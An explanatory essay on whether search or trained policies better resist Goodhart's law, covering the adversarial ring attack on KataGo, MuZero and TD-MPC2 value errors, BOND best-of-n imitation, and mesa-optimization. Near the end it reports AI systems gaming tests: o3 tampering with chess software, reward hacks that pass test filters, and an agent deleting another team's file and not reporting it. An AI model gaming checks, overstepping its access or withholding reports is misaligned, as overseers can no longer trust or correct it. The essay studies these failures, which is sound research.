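| Game | DQN without search | Search to depth 1 | Search to depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 2,093 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 385 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 1,644 | 4,021 |
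| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 675 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 229,129 | 345,742 |

At depth 4, search helped in all five games, even though it was so slow that the agents saw only about a thirtieth as many frames. At depth 1, it did worse than no search in two games. The comparison is less controlled than the first experiment, because the agents with search could use the emulator and plain DQN could not. But it shows that uncorrected search can work well when the network has trained alongside it.

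A second protection is the policy prior, which limits where the search looks. As in AlphaGo, the search adds a bonus to each move's average value in proportion to its prior. In MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, the bonus is

$$c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where, as before, $P(s,a)$ is the move's prior and $N(s,a)$ its number of visits, $N(s)$ is the total for the position, and $c$ is about 1.3. After 800 simulations, an untried move with a prior of 10% has a bonus of about 3.6, and one with a prior of 0.1% has a bonus of 0.04. If values run from 0 to 1, the search will soon try the first move but probably not the second. However badly the value network overrates the positions behind the second move, those scores never enter the search. The Atari search had no such filter and scored every sequence.

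Averaging the evaluator's scores also reduces the effect of its errors. Suppose a move leads to 200 positions of equal worth, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score overstates the truth by about 2.7 on average, while the mean of all 200 is typically off by only 0.07. Monte Carlo tree search averages scores but returns more often to lines that score well, so its error falls between the two. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the scores share.

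Finally, when a simulation reaches the end of a board game, the program uses the real result instead of the network's estimate, much as exact scores for checkmate protect ordinary chess programs from the pathology of minimax.

### When the search leaves familiar territory

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero lacks some of these protections because it searches with a learned model instead of the actual rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, notes that errors can compound during planning when a system learns its model separately from the way it will use it. MuZero's model therefore predicts the rewards, values and likely moves that the search needs, rather than the next screen or board.

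He, Moerland and colleagues (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023) trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. They compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of four or eight actions from a sample of states. The model's error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to take. Errors also grew with the length of the prediction, even under the agent's own policy.

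In the next part of the study, MuZero searched without its policy prior, giving every action the same prior probability. Random play inside the learned model also replaced the value network, so this part tests errors in predicted rewards and states rather than in the value network.

Without a prior, the search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but far less well than the same search with an exact simulator. With the prior restored, searching with the learned model improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout.

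A prior also saves time by directing a search to promising moves, but this does not seem to fully explain its benefit. With an exact simulator in the pole and spacecraft tasks, more simulations largely closed the gap between searching with and without a prior, but with the learned model the gap closed much more slowly. In the pole task, He and colleagues also confirmed directly that searches with a prior stayed closer to the policy, as measured by KL divergence, and had smaller prediction errors. They cite a result by Grill and colleagues that a search of this kind approximately solves an optimization problem with a penalty for moving away from the policy, so the prior acts much like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

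Staying near the policy also limits what search can achieve. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later, so even a thorough search of an early model could not have identified them reliably. He and colleagues also cite Hamrick and colleagues, who found that in most of their domains MuZero did little better when searching at decision time than when using its policy network alone. There, search helped mainly during training, by producing better data for the policy to learn from.

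### Attacks on KataGo

Self-play corrects errors only in the positions it reaches. An opponent can steer a game into other positions, which is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. Wang and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo in this way. The attacking programs played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could run its network on any position but had no access to its weights. Amateurs easily beat the attacking programs.

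The first attack tricks KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and KataGo is behind under the scoring rules in use. In 250 test games without search, the value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. The attack won 99.9% of games against the network alone and 15% when KataGo ran eight simulations per move, and it no longer worked at 32. The loss was only a move away, so even a small search could reach the end of the game and use the real result.

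The second attack works against much deeper search. The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. A human player of KataGo's strength would easily see the threat.

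KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested that defense and two others: training a copy of KataGo over nine rounds against ever newer attacks, and building a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows the attackers' success by the number of simulations the defending program ran per move.

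| Attack | Defending program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | KataGo, 2022 | 99.9% with no search, 15% at 8 |
| Ring | KataGo, 2022 | 100% with no search, 97% at 4,096, 82% at 1 million, 72% at 10 million |
| Ring, retrained | KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Ring, retrained again | KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Ring, from the nine rounds | KataGo after nine rounds | 42% at 65,536 |
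| Ring, trained separately | KataGo after nine rounds | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Ring, retrained | Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 |

The figures for 1 million and 10 million simulations come from 50 games each, and the figure for 100,000 comes from 40, so all three are approximate. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Wherever the table lists more than one search size, the attacker won less often against a larger search, which is the reverse of the Atari result. The error was already in KataGo's network, which lost every game without search, and searching prevented some of those losses.

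The attacking programs' win rates may have fallen for reasons other than search correcting the error. These programs predicted KataGo's replies as if it did no search, so their predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. KataGo might also have avoided making rings for unrelated reasons. To rule out these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten lost games, found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won, and ran the search again from there. With the original 1,600 simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. It found a winning move in two positions with 5,000 simulations, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

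Those games came from an early version of the attack. The finished version had trained against deeper searches. In 25 games against KataGo at 10 million simulations, its capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 of the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million simulations per move. Even with 1 billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five.

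Averaging helps little here because the network misjudges nearly every position in that part of the tree while the ring is on the board. The search corrects itself only when enough simulations approach the capture, and the policy prior may make that harder because it comes from the same network. An attacker who delays the capture by a few moves can make a vastly larger search necessary.

Training against known attacks protected KataGo from those attacks but not from variations on them. After nine rounds of this training, the defended program won at least 95% of its games against earlier attackers when it ran 256 simulations per move. The separately trained attack in the table then beat it, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also found a new type of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid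 it to recapture. That attack beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, though it won less often against deeper search.

The vision transformer also loses, so this weakness is not limited to one kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself, with the same blind spots, may never learn how such rings get captured.

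### Planning with learned values in robot control

Robots and simulated bodies can take any of a continuous range of actions, so a program can't list them all. In model-predictive control, the program samples many short sequences of actions, predicts their results, shifts its sampling toward the better ones and repeats. It then carries out the first action of the resulting plan and starts again. TD-MPC2, a widely used method of this type, predicts a few steps with a learned model and scores each plan by

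$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z_h,a_h)+\gamma^H V(z_H)$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward, $z_h$ is the predicted state after $h$ steps, and $V$ is a learned value for the state at the end of the plan.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the actual returns its policy network achieved over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple one-legged hopper, 231% for a trotting dog, 746% for a humanoid sliding task and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controls.

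According to Lin and colleagues, these errors persist because the planner chooses the agent's actions, while the value network learns from the actions that the policy network would pick. The policy network learns to pick actions with high values, so it may prefer an overrated action that the planner avoids. The agent then never tries that action, and the error remains. The paper illustrates this with a map of six states, two of them endpoints. When the agent starts on the left, one-step planning always finds the endpoint with a reward of 10, so the agent never visits the other endpoint, whose value is too high. When it starts on the right, the inflated value leads it to the worse endpoint. An agent that followed its values without planning would have gone to the overrated endpoint at once and corrected the mistake.

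Planning can therefore protect a program from an error and, for the same reason, allow the error to persist. In theory, planning also makes performance less sensitive to errors in the value network, but Lin and colleagues prove a reduction only by a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$, which is about 2% for three steps ($H=3$) and $\gamma=0.99$.

The remedy, which changes fewer than ten lines of code, adds a penalty during training that keeps the policy network close to the planner's past actions. This greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid tasks. On two tasks, a version whose policy only imitated the planner, without pursuing high values, did nearly as well. The main benefit therefore apparently comes from keeping the policy away from actions that the planner never tries.

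These figures don't show that the planner exploited the value network, since a uniform overestimate doesn't change the ranking of plans. Lin and colleagues measured the average error at the start of an episode, whereas exploitation would produce larger errors at the end of the plans the planner chose than at the end of those it rejected. The planner also generally outperforms the policy network, according to *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), so planning was useful despite the errors.

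The values can also be too low. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* points out that $V$ estimates what the weaker policy network would earn after the plan ends, even though the planner will still be in control. It therefore trains the policy to imitate the planner. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's values on the actions of a much stronger policy in a dog-running task. A version trained without the planner severely underestimated the value of these actions, apparently because it had never been trained on such successful behavior. Training with the planner partly corrected this, since the planner's random samples led the agent to try more kinds of action.

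A September 2026 method brings the approach of the Bellman correction to this kind of planning. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, train several value networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of unreliability. If $u$ is the standard deviation of their estimates for the end of a plan, the planner uses

$$V - \eta(u)\,u$$

where $\eta$ rises from 0 toward 0.5 as the disagreement grows relative to its recent average. At average disagreement $\eta$ is 0.25, so a standard deviation of 8 points costs a plan 2 points.

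The full method includes two changes to training besides the disagreement penalty. On a difficult balancing task for a humanoid, it scored 387, compared with 206 without the penalty and 98 for Lin and colleagues' method. On a hurdles task, the scores were 466, 296 and 199. But each score is an average of three training runs that differed widely, and the gains from the penalty are only about 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors. Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested the penalty separately only on these two tasks, where the full method had improved most. The full method beat Lin and colleagues' method on eight of 13 humanoid tasks and did worse on the other five. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the value networks share, and they could easily share errors because they learned from the same data.

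## Are amortized policies less prone to Goodhart's law?

The idea that amortized policies are safer than runtime search draws on essays by the AI researchers Millidge and Alex Turner. Neither claims outright that amortized policies resist Goodhart's law, and that connection comes partly from their readers.

### What Millidge and Turner argue

Millidge argues that direct optimizers and amortized policies use extra computing power differently. A direct optimizer, such as a program that searches a tree of moves, searches further and can reach behavior that "diverges arbitrarily from its previous behaviour". An amortized policy fits its training data better. With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer would find the best solution by its own objective, while the amortized policy would reproduce the range of solutions that its data support. Millidge therefore expects an amortized policy's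 behavior in unfamiliar situations to "concentrate around previous behaviour". If the data make dangerous behavior improbable, a better fit makes the policy safer, and the main remaining risk is that the network generalizes badly.

This argument is about predictability, and a policy that predictably repeats its training data can still be bad if the data are bad. In a discussion of Goodhart's law in the comments on the post, one reader suggested comparing reinforcement learning on a reward model with using the same model's scores to pick among samples. The reader took the different curves that Gao and colleagues had measured as evidence that the two methods really differ.

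In a series of essays from 2022, Turner considers a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Turner argues that if the actor's only aim is a high rating, it is "positively searching for adversarial inputs", meaning plans that fool the grader. Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, and in the other he wants to work hard. At first both boys study. Then the first boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates plans that involve spending time near the teacher, so he studies a little less and visits the gym more. The second boy has no reason to look for plans that his mother overrates.

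Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. But Turner acknowledges that someone who picks the most promising of three research projects will make only small errors, because none of the three was designed to fool anyone. By the same reasoning, picking the best of four ordinary answers should cause only small errors. Turner also excludes the use of a grader during training. The essays are about what a finished agent is trying to do, so they don't imply that a policy trained on a reward model's scores is free of the reward model's errors.

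Together with the readers' additions, these ideas suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Search puts new pressure on the evaluator in every case.
2. An amortized policy does not consult the evaluator when it acts.
3. It therefore stays close to behavior already seen in training.
4. That behavior contains few evaluator errors.

### New pressure in every case

Best-of-n optimizes against the evaluator anew with each query, because it draws new samples and picks the one with the highest score. Whether this is worse than training a policy on the scores depends on what the evaluator's errors have in common.

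In a hypothetical example, one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers to any prompt contains a mistake that makes the reward model rate the answer above all those without such a mistake, and the mistakes on different prompts have nothing in common. Best-of-1,000 sampling returns a faulty answer to 63% of new prompts. A policy trained on the same scores may learn the faulty answers to its training prompts, but it learns nothing from them about which answers the reward model would overrate on new prompts, so its error rate there stays near one in 1,000.

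Now suppose that every overrated answer contains the same flattering phrase. Best-of-1,000 sampling still returns an overrated answer 63% of the time. Training, however, makes the phrase more likely on every prompt, and the policy may end up using it in nearly all its answers. Training is therefore more dangerous than search when one trick works on every prompt, but less dangerous when each error is specific to one prompt.

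Earlier experiments contain likely examples of both. Training against a faulty object detector produced better images than using it to select images, perhaps because the detector's mistakes about single images partly cancelled out during training. A policy can exploit an evaluator's preference for long answers on almost any prompt. In the experiment with human judges, PPO's answers were longer than those of best-of-16.

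A commenter on Turner's essays objected that search is harmless when the evaluator is exact, as in Go, where the rules determine who has won. But until a game ends, Go programs rely on a learned value network, whose errors made the ring attack on KataGo possible. Turner concedes one exception, which is an evaluator that gives a score of 1 to a single plan its designers wrote out and 0 to everything else. That evaluator has no errors to exploit, but searching with it can't find a plan the designers hadn't already thought of, and finding new plans is usually the reason for searching.

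The same commenter suggested that an AI with well-calibrated estimates of its evaluator's uncertainty could limit the damage. Corrections of this kind did help the Atari agents. Turner, quoting an older article on Goodhart's law, replied that uncertainty estimates have flaws too, and that a wide enough search will find them.

### Acting without the evaluator

An amortized policy answers without calling an evaluator, so its users' queries don't optimize against one any further. But if the policy was trained by reinforcement learning, that optimization already happened during training, because a run that scores millions of answers is itself a long search. Best-of-n discards what it finds after each query, whereas training stores it in the policy's weights. The policy would therefore keep producing the kinds of answer that the reward model overrated, even if the developer deleted the reward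 model after training.

Turner's account of training is compatible with this. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, which covers only policy-gradient methods such as PPO, Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat a pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and leave the pizza. Turner argues that these methods don't inherently produce such an agent, because reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and these need not include any interest in reward.

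Turner later distinguished reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a coding model might hard-code the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. It could do so from habit, without aiming for reward. The distinction matters for predicting what the model would do in a new situation, but Goodhart's law applies either way, because the program passes the tests but doesn't work.

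So the second premise is true of the reward model as a separate program, but this removes only the errors that would arise from new searches, and those that training has already found remain.

### Staying close to familiar behavior

A model that imitates a set of human answers has a fixed target, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training examples, so the examples change as the policy changes. A commenter on Millidge's post said that developers would spend extra computing power mainly on generating more experience. With enough of it, the training data would include the same unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and the policy would learn them. Someone would have to check the data to keep them out, and the commenter doubted this would be easier than checking the options in a search.

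Millidge suggests that scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, could make behavior in unfamiliar situations predictable before deployment. Another reader agreed that errors in such situations should become less common, but doubted that anyone could say by how much, because nobody can list all the ways a situation might be unfamiliar.

Familiar behavior isn't always safe either. KataGo's network lost to the ring attack when it played without search. It presumably played much as it had against itself, in positions where that was a mistake.

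### Policies trained to imitate best-of-n

A policy trained to give the answers that a search would have given is a good test of whether searching at decision time matters in itself. Two groups independently developed similar methods for building such policies, mainly to save computing power. Google DeepMind's method appears in *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), and the other appears in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024).

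Both start from the distribution of answers that best-of-n returns. If $u(y)$ is the proxy percentile of answer $y$, and ties and repeated samples are negligible, that distribution is

$$\pi_n(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,u(y)^{\,n-1} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big((n-1)\ln u(y)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base policy. As Sessa and colleagues observe, this is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if the reward is $\ln u(y)$ and the strength of the penalty is $1/(n-1)$. A search and a training run can therefore arrive at exactly the same policy. If best-of-1,000 returns an exploit 63% of the time, so does a perfect copy, although the copy draws a single sample and never calls the reward model. In that case the lack of an evaluator at decision time makes no difference to the errors that reach the user.

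Real copies are imperfect, and their errors depend on how training measures the mismatch. Training the policy on best-of-n's picks penalizes it for giving low probability to anything that best-of-n returns, which tends to spread probability too widely. Penalizing the policy for producing answers that best-of-n seldom returns tends to concentrate probability on a few of the answers that best-of-n returns most often. An exploit that best-of-n returns in most cases could then become nearly universal in the copy, while one that it returns in 5% of cases could disappear. Sessa and colleagues combine the two measures with equal weights, which reduced both kinds of mismatch in a test on summarizing news articles.

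The method can also move a policy a long way in small steps. If a policy already imitates best-of-2, running best-of-2 on it is equivalent to running best-of-4 on the original policy, and each further round doubles $n$.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent n | KL divergence from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 10.1 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 26.7 |

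In the practical version, J-BOND, each training step draws one answer from the current policy and two from an anchor, which is an average of recent policies. The step makes the better anchor answer more likely and penalizes the policy's own answer if it scores below both anchor answers. The anchor then moves slightly toward the policy. Google used this procedure to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

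Even if no training round compares more than three answers, 40 rounds of perfect copying would imitate a search over a trillion. Each round keeps the policy close to the previous one, but the full run can take it far from the base policy. In practice, copying errors accumulate, and training can't copy an answer it never samples. But it can still reach a rare exploit, such as an answer with twelve flattering phrases, through a series of common improvements.

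Sessa and colleagues found that the reward leveled off early when they trained a policy to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling with a fixed $n$, but kept rising when they repeated the imitation over several rounds. That reward is a proxy score, so its rise doesn't show that the summaries kept improving. The researchers warn that too large an $n$ will eventually cause overoptimization, as it does in ordinary search.

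They also conjecture that a reward of $\ln u$ is harder to exploit than a raw score. This reward depends only on the ranking, and it rewards avoiding bad answers more than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th adds 3.9 to the reward, while moving from the 50th to the 100th adds only 0.7. This should help if the reward model gives some answers absurdly high scores, but it helps less if a bad answer ranks first. At n = 1,000, the ideal policy still favors the top of the ranking over the 99th percentile by a factor of about 23,000.

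Amini and colleagues tested their method on film reviews. The base policy was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on reviews, and the reward was the probability that a sentiment classifier assigned to "positive". They compared how well four trained policies performed at a given KL divergence. In both of their comparisons, half of the best tradeoffs came from their method. Best-of-n itself did better still, and their method came closest to it. Training on the outputs that best-of-n picked worked poorly, much as it had in the experiment with human judges.

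They also show that as $n$ grows without limit, the ideal policy produces only the single text with the highest reward. For a sentiment classifier, that text might be a string of superlatives that nobody would want to read. The trained policy would then write it every time, and switching off search would not help because the policy doesn't use any.

### Good examples and examples picked by score

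The last premise, that the training behavior contains few evaluator errors, is plausible for a model trained on answers that skilled people wrote. Those answers contain mistakes, but nobody selected them because a reward model overrated them. Reinforcement learning, however, makes behavior more common when it scores highly, so it tends to add behavior that the reward model overrates.

A commenter on Turner's essays made a similar point about the boy who truly wants to work hard. Suppose a trainer rewards an AI for finding diamonds but sometimes mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones. The AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. The trainer's error would then be part of the AI's values, even though the AI isn't trying to fool anyone. This replaces the risk of a flawed grader with that of flawed values, and the commenter argued that one has to compare the two risks before preferring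 either.

Even imitation can pass on an evaluator's errors if the evaluator chose the examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained smaller models on number-puzzle solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. The evaluator was a test program rather than a learned model. Following common practice, the paper kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were reward hacks, and the smaller models trained on the whole set five times.

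Such a filter can't remove hacks, because hacks pass the test by definition. It can also make them more common among the solutions that remain. If 1% of all solutions are hacks and half of the honest attempts fail, hacks make up about 2% of the solutions that pass. The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning without this first stage. Some of these models learned to hack and others didn't, so training on a flawed score doesn't always lead a policy to exploit it.

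Larger models have exploited flawed tests too. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 was told to beat a much stronger chess engine and usually tampered with the game's software instead.

More recent results vary widely between models. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

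These rates also include behavior other than exploiting a faulty score. For example, one agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The rates also can't show which training methods made the difference. If all these agents act mainly as trained policies, as seems likely, a policy can exploit scoring errors often even without a separate evaluator at decision time, and it can also learn to do so very rarely.

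### Correcting a policy or capping a search

Defenders of amortized policies can reply that a policy's errors do not change after training. A developer can look for them and correct them before release, whereas runtime search may find a new error in the evaluator on any query. If an exploit appears in 1% of a policy's answers, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

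The developer can audit a search in the same way, but this takes more computation, since 300 answers from a best-of-1,000 system require 300,000 samples. In both cases someone has to recognize the exploit, which is hard if the answer is persuasive enough to fool a reward model trained on human judgments. An audit also covers only the kinds of prompt the developer thought to include. For example, KataGo's developers could have sampled any number of ordinary games without learning about the ring attack.

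Exploits are harder to correct than to detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model after a policy had exploited it. The researchers listed the exploits, used answers from the training run to build about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted them, and trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. When they trained a policy on the new model, the policy's score on a separate benchmark, MindEval, again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The repair had dealt with known exploits, but the policy apparently found others.

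Repeatedly retraining the reward model can still help. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank over successive rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimization. It was probably more reliable because restarting discards the exploits that earlier rounds had stored in the policy's weights.

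Better reward models help both search and amortized policies. The advantage of an amortized policy is that developers can also correct it directly, for example by training it on better answers to the prompts where it failed.

Search has a different advantage in that its developer can lower $n$ or switch search off without retraining. If the base policy was trained only on human answers, switching search off removes the evaluator's influence entirely, which isn't possible with a policy trained on the evaluator's scores. The developer can also limit search in advance, for example with soft best-of-n, whose true score nearly leveled off in Khalaf and colleagues' experiment.

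Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure quality by win rate (how often an answer beats a competing answer in a direct comparison) rather than by average true score. They argue that win rate is closer to how developers train and test reward models. Ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this measure, but they propose a variant that provably eliminates it while keeping the best possible statistical performance. Because win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally, the guarantee is less reassuring where rare disasters are the main concern.

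Both replies therefore have some force. An amortized policy is cheaper to inspect before release, and a search is easier to restrain afterwards.

### Search inside a trained network

The discussion so far has assumed that an amortized policy doesn't search, but Millidge's post raises the possibility that it searches internally. For some problems, the best way to get from a situation to its solution may be to solve the problem from scratch each time, so training might produce a network that does this. AI safety researchers call such a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

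Millidge considers internal search unlikely within a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of steps and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does. Some commenters found this too confident, because nobody knows what architecture such a search would need. Others pointed out that a language model takes its own earlier words as input, so it can carry results from one pass to the next, as Millidge's post also notes. Commenters had also seen models write better programs when they planned first.

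Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have since made the limit on a single pass less important. In its chain of thought, such a model can propose an approach, judge it unpromising and try another. This is a search with the model's own judgment as the evaluator, whether or not anything similar happens inside a single pass.

Goal-directed behavior alone doesn't prove that a network is searching. Another commenter argued that large-scale training could also give a network rules of thumb that usually lead toward a goal, without it comparing options at decision time. Such a network would behave like a searching one in familiar situations but might behave very differently in unfamiliar ones.

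If a trained network did search against an internal evaluator, the second premise would hold only in the narrow sense that the policy calls no external reward model. The policy would still choose by learned scores in every new case, and more thinking could select for errors in those scores. The internal evaluator would also be a proxy for a proxy, since it learned from an imperfect reward model. In the earlier example of 1,000 options with normally distributed values and errors, the winner had a true value of 2.29 and an overestimate of 2.29. Adding a second independent error of the same size lowers the winner's true value to 1.87 and raises the overestimate to 3.74.

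The remedies for external search would be harder to apply to internal search. In best-of-n, a developer can set $n$, inspect the scores and lower those of unfamiliar answers. In an internal search, the developer might be able to limit the length of the written reasoning, but could not inspect or adjust the options and their scores unless someone first found them inside the network.

This part of Turner's argument applies most directly to trained policies. The boy who wants high ratings looks for plans that score well under his mental model of his mother, without asking her about each one. Training on a reward model could produce a network like him or one like the boy who wants to work hard, and the scores would not distinguish the two networks as long as they behaved the same way.

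Turner doesn't think every internal search is dangerous. An AI that wants diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking would predict that looking for plans that fool its judgment leads to few diamonds, so it would avoid such plans. In Turner's rough sketch, such an AI considers five changes to its current plan at a time and adopts one that looks like an improvement, rather than searching all possible plans for the highest score.

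A commenter doubted that this avoids the problem. Suppose the AI finds a more efficient way to make diamonds that leaves some impurities, and must decide whether the result still counts as a diamond. If it cared strongly about efficiency, it would keep finding such borderline cases and would have to prevent its own plans from distorting its concept of a diamond. Turner replies that the AI may come across errors by accident but has no desire to find them. However, the selection bias described earlier can occur without that desire. It depends on how many options the AI compares and how large its errors are, so the benefit of Turner's design would come from considering fewer and more ordinary plans.

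Turner has also become less confident that trained models won't pursue reward for its own sake. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already learned what reward is and been trained on text about AIs that seek it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner still predicts that it won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

If a model's ratings of its chosen answers rose with thinking time while the answers' true scores fell, that would be one sign that an internal search was exploiting its own evaluator. As with game programs, a fall in true scores alone would not be enough to show this.
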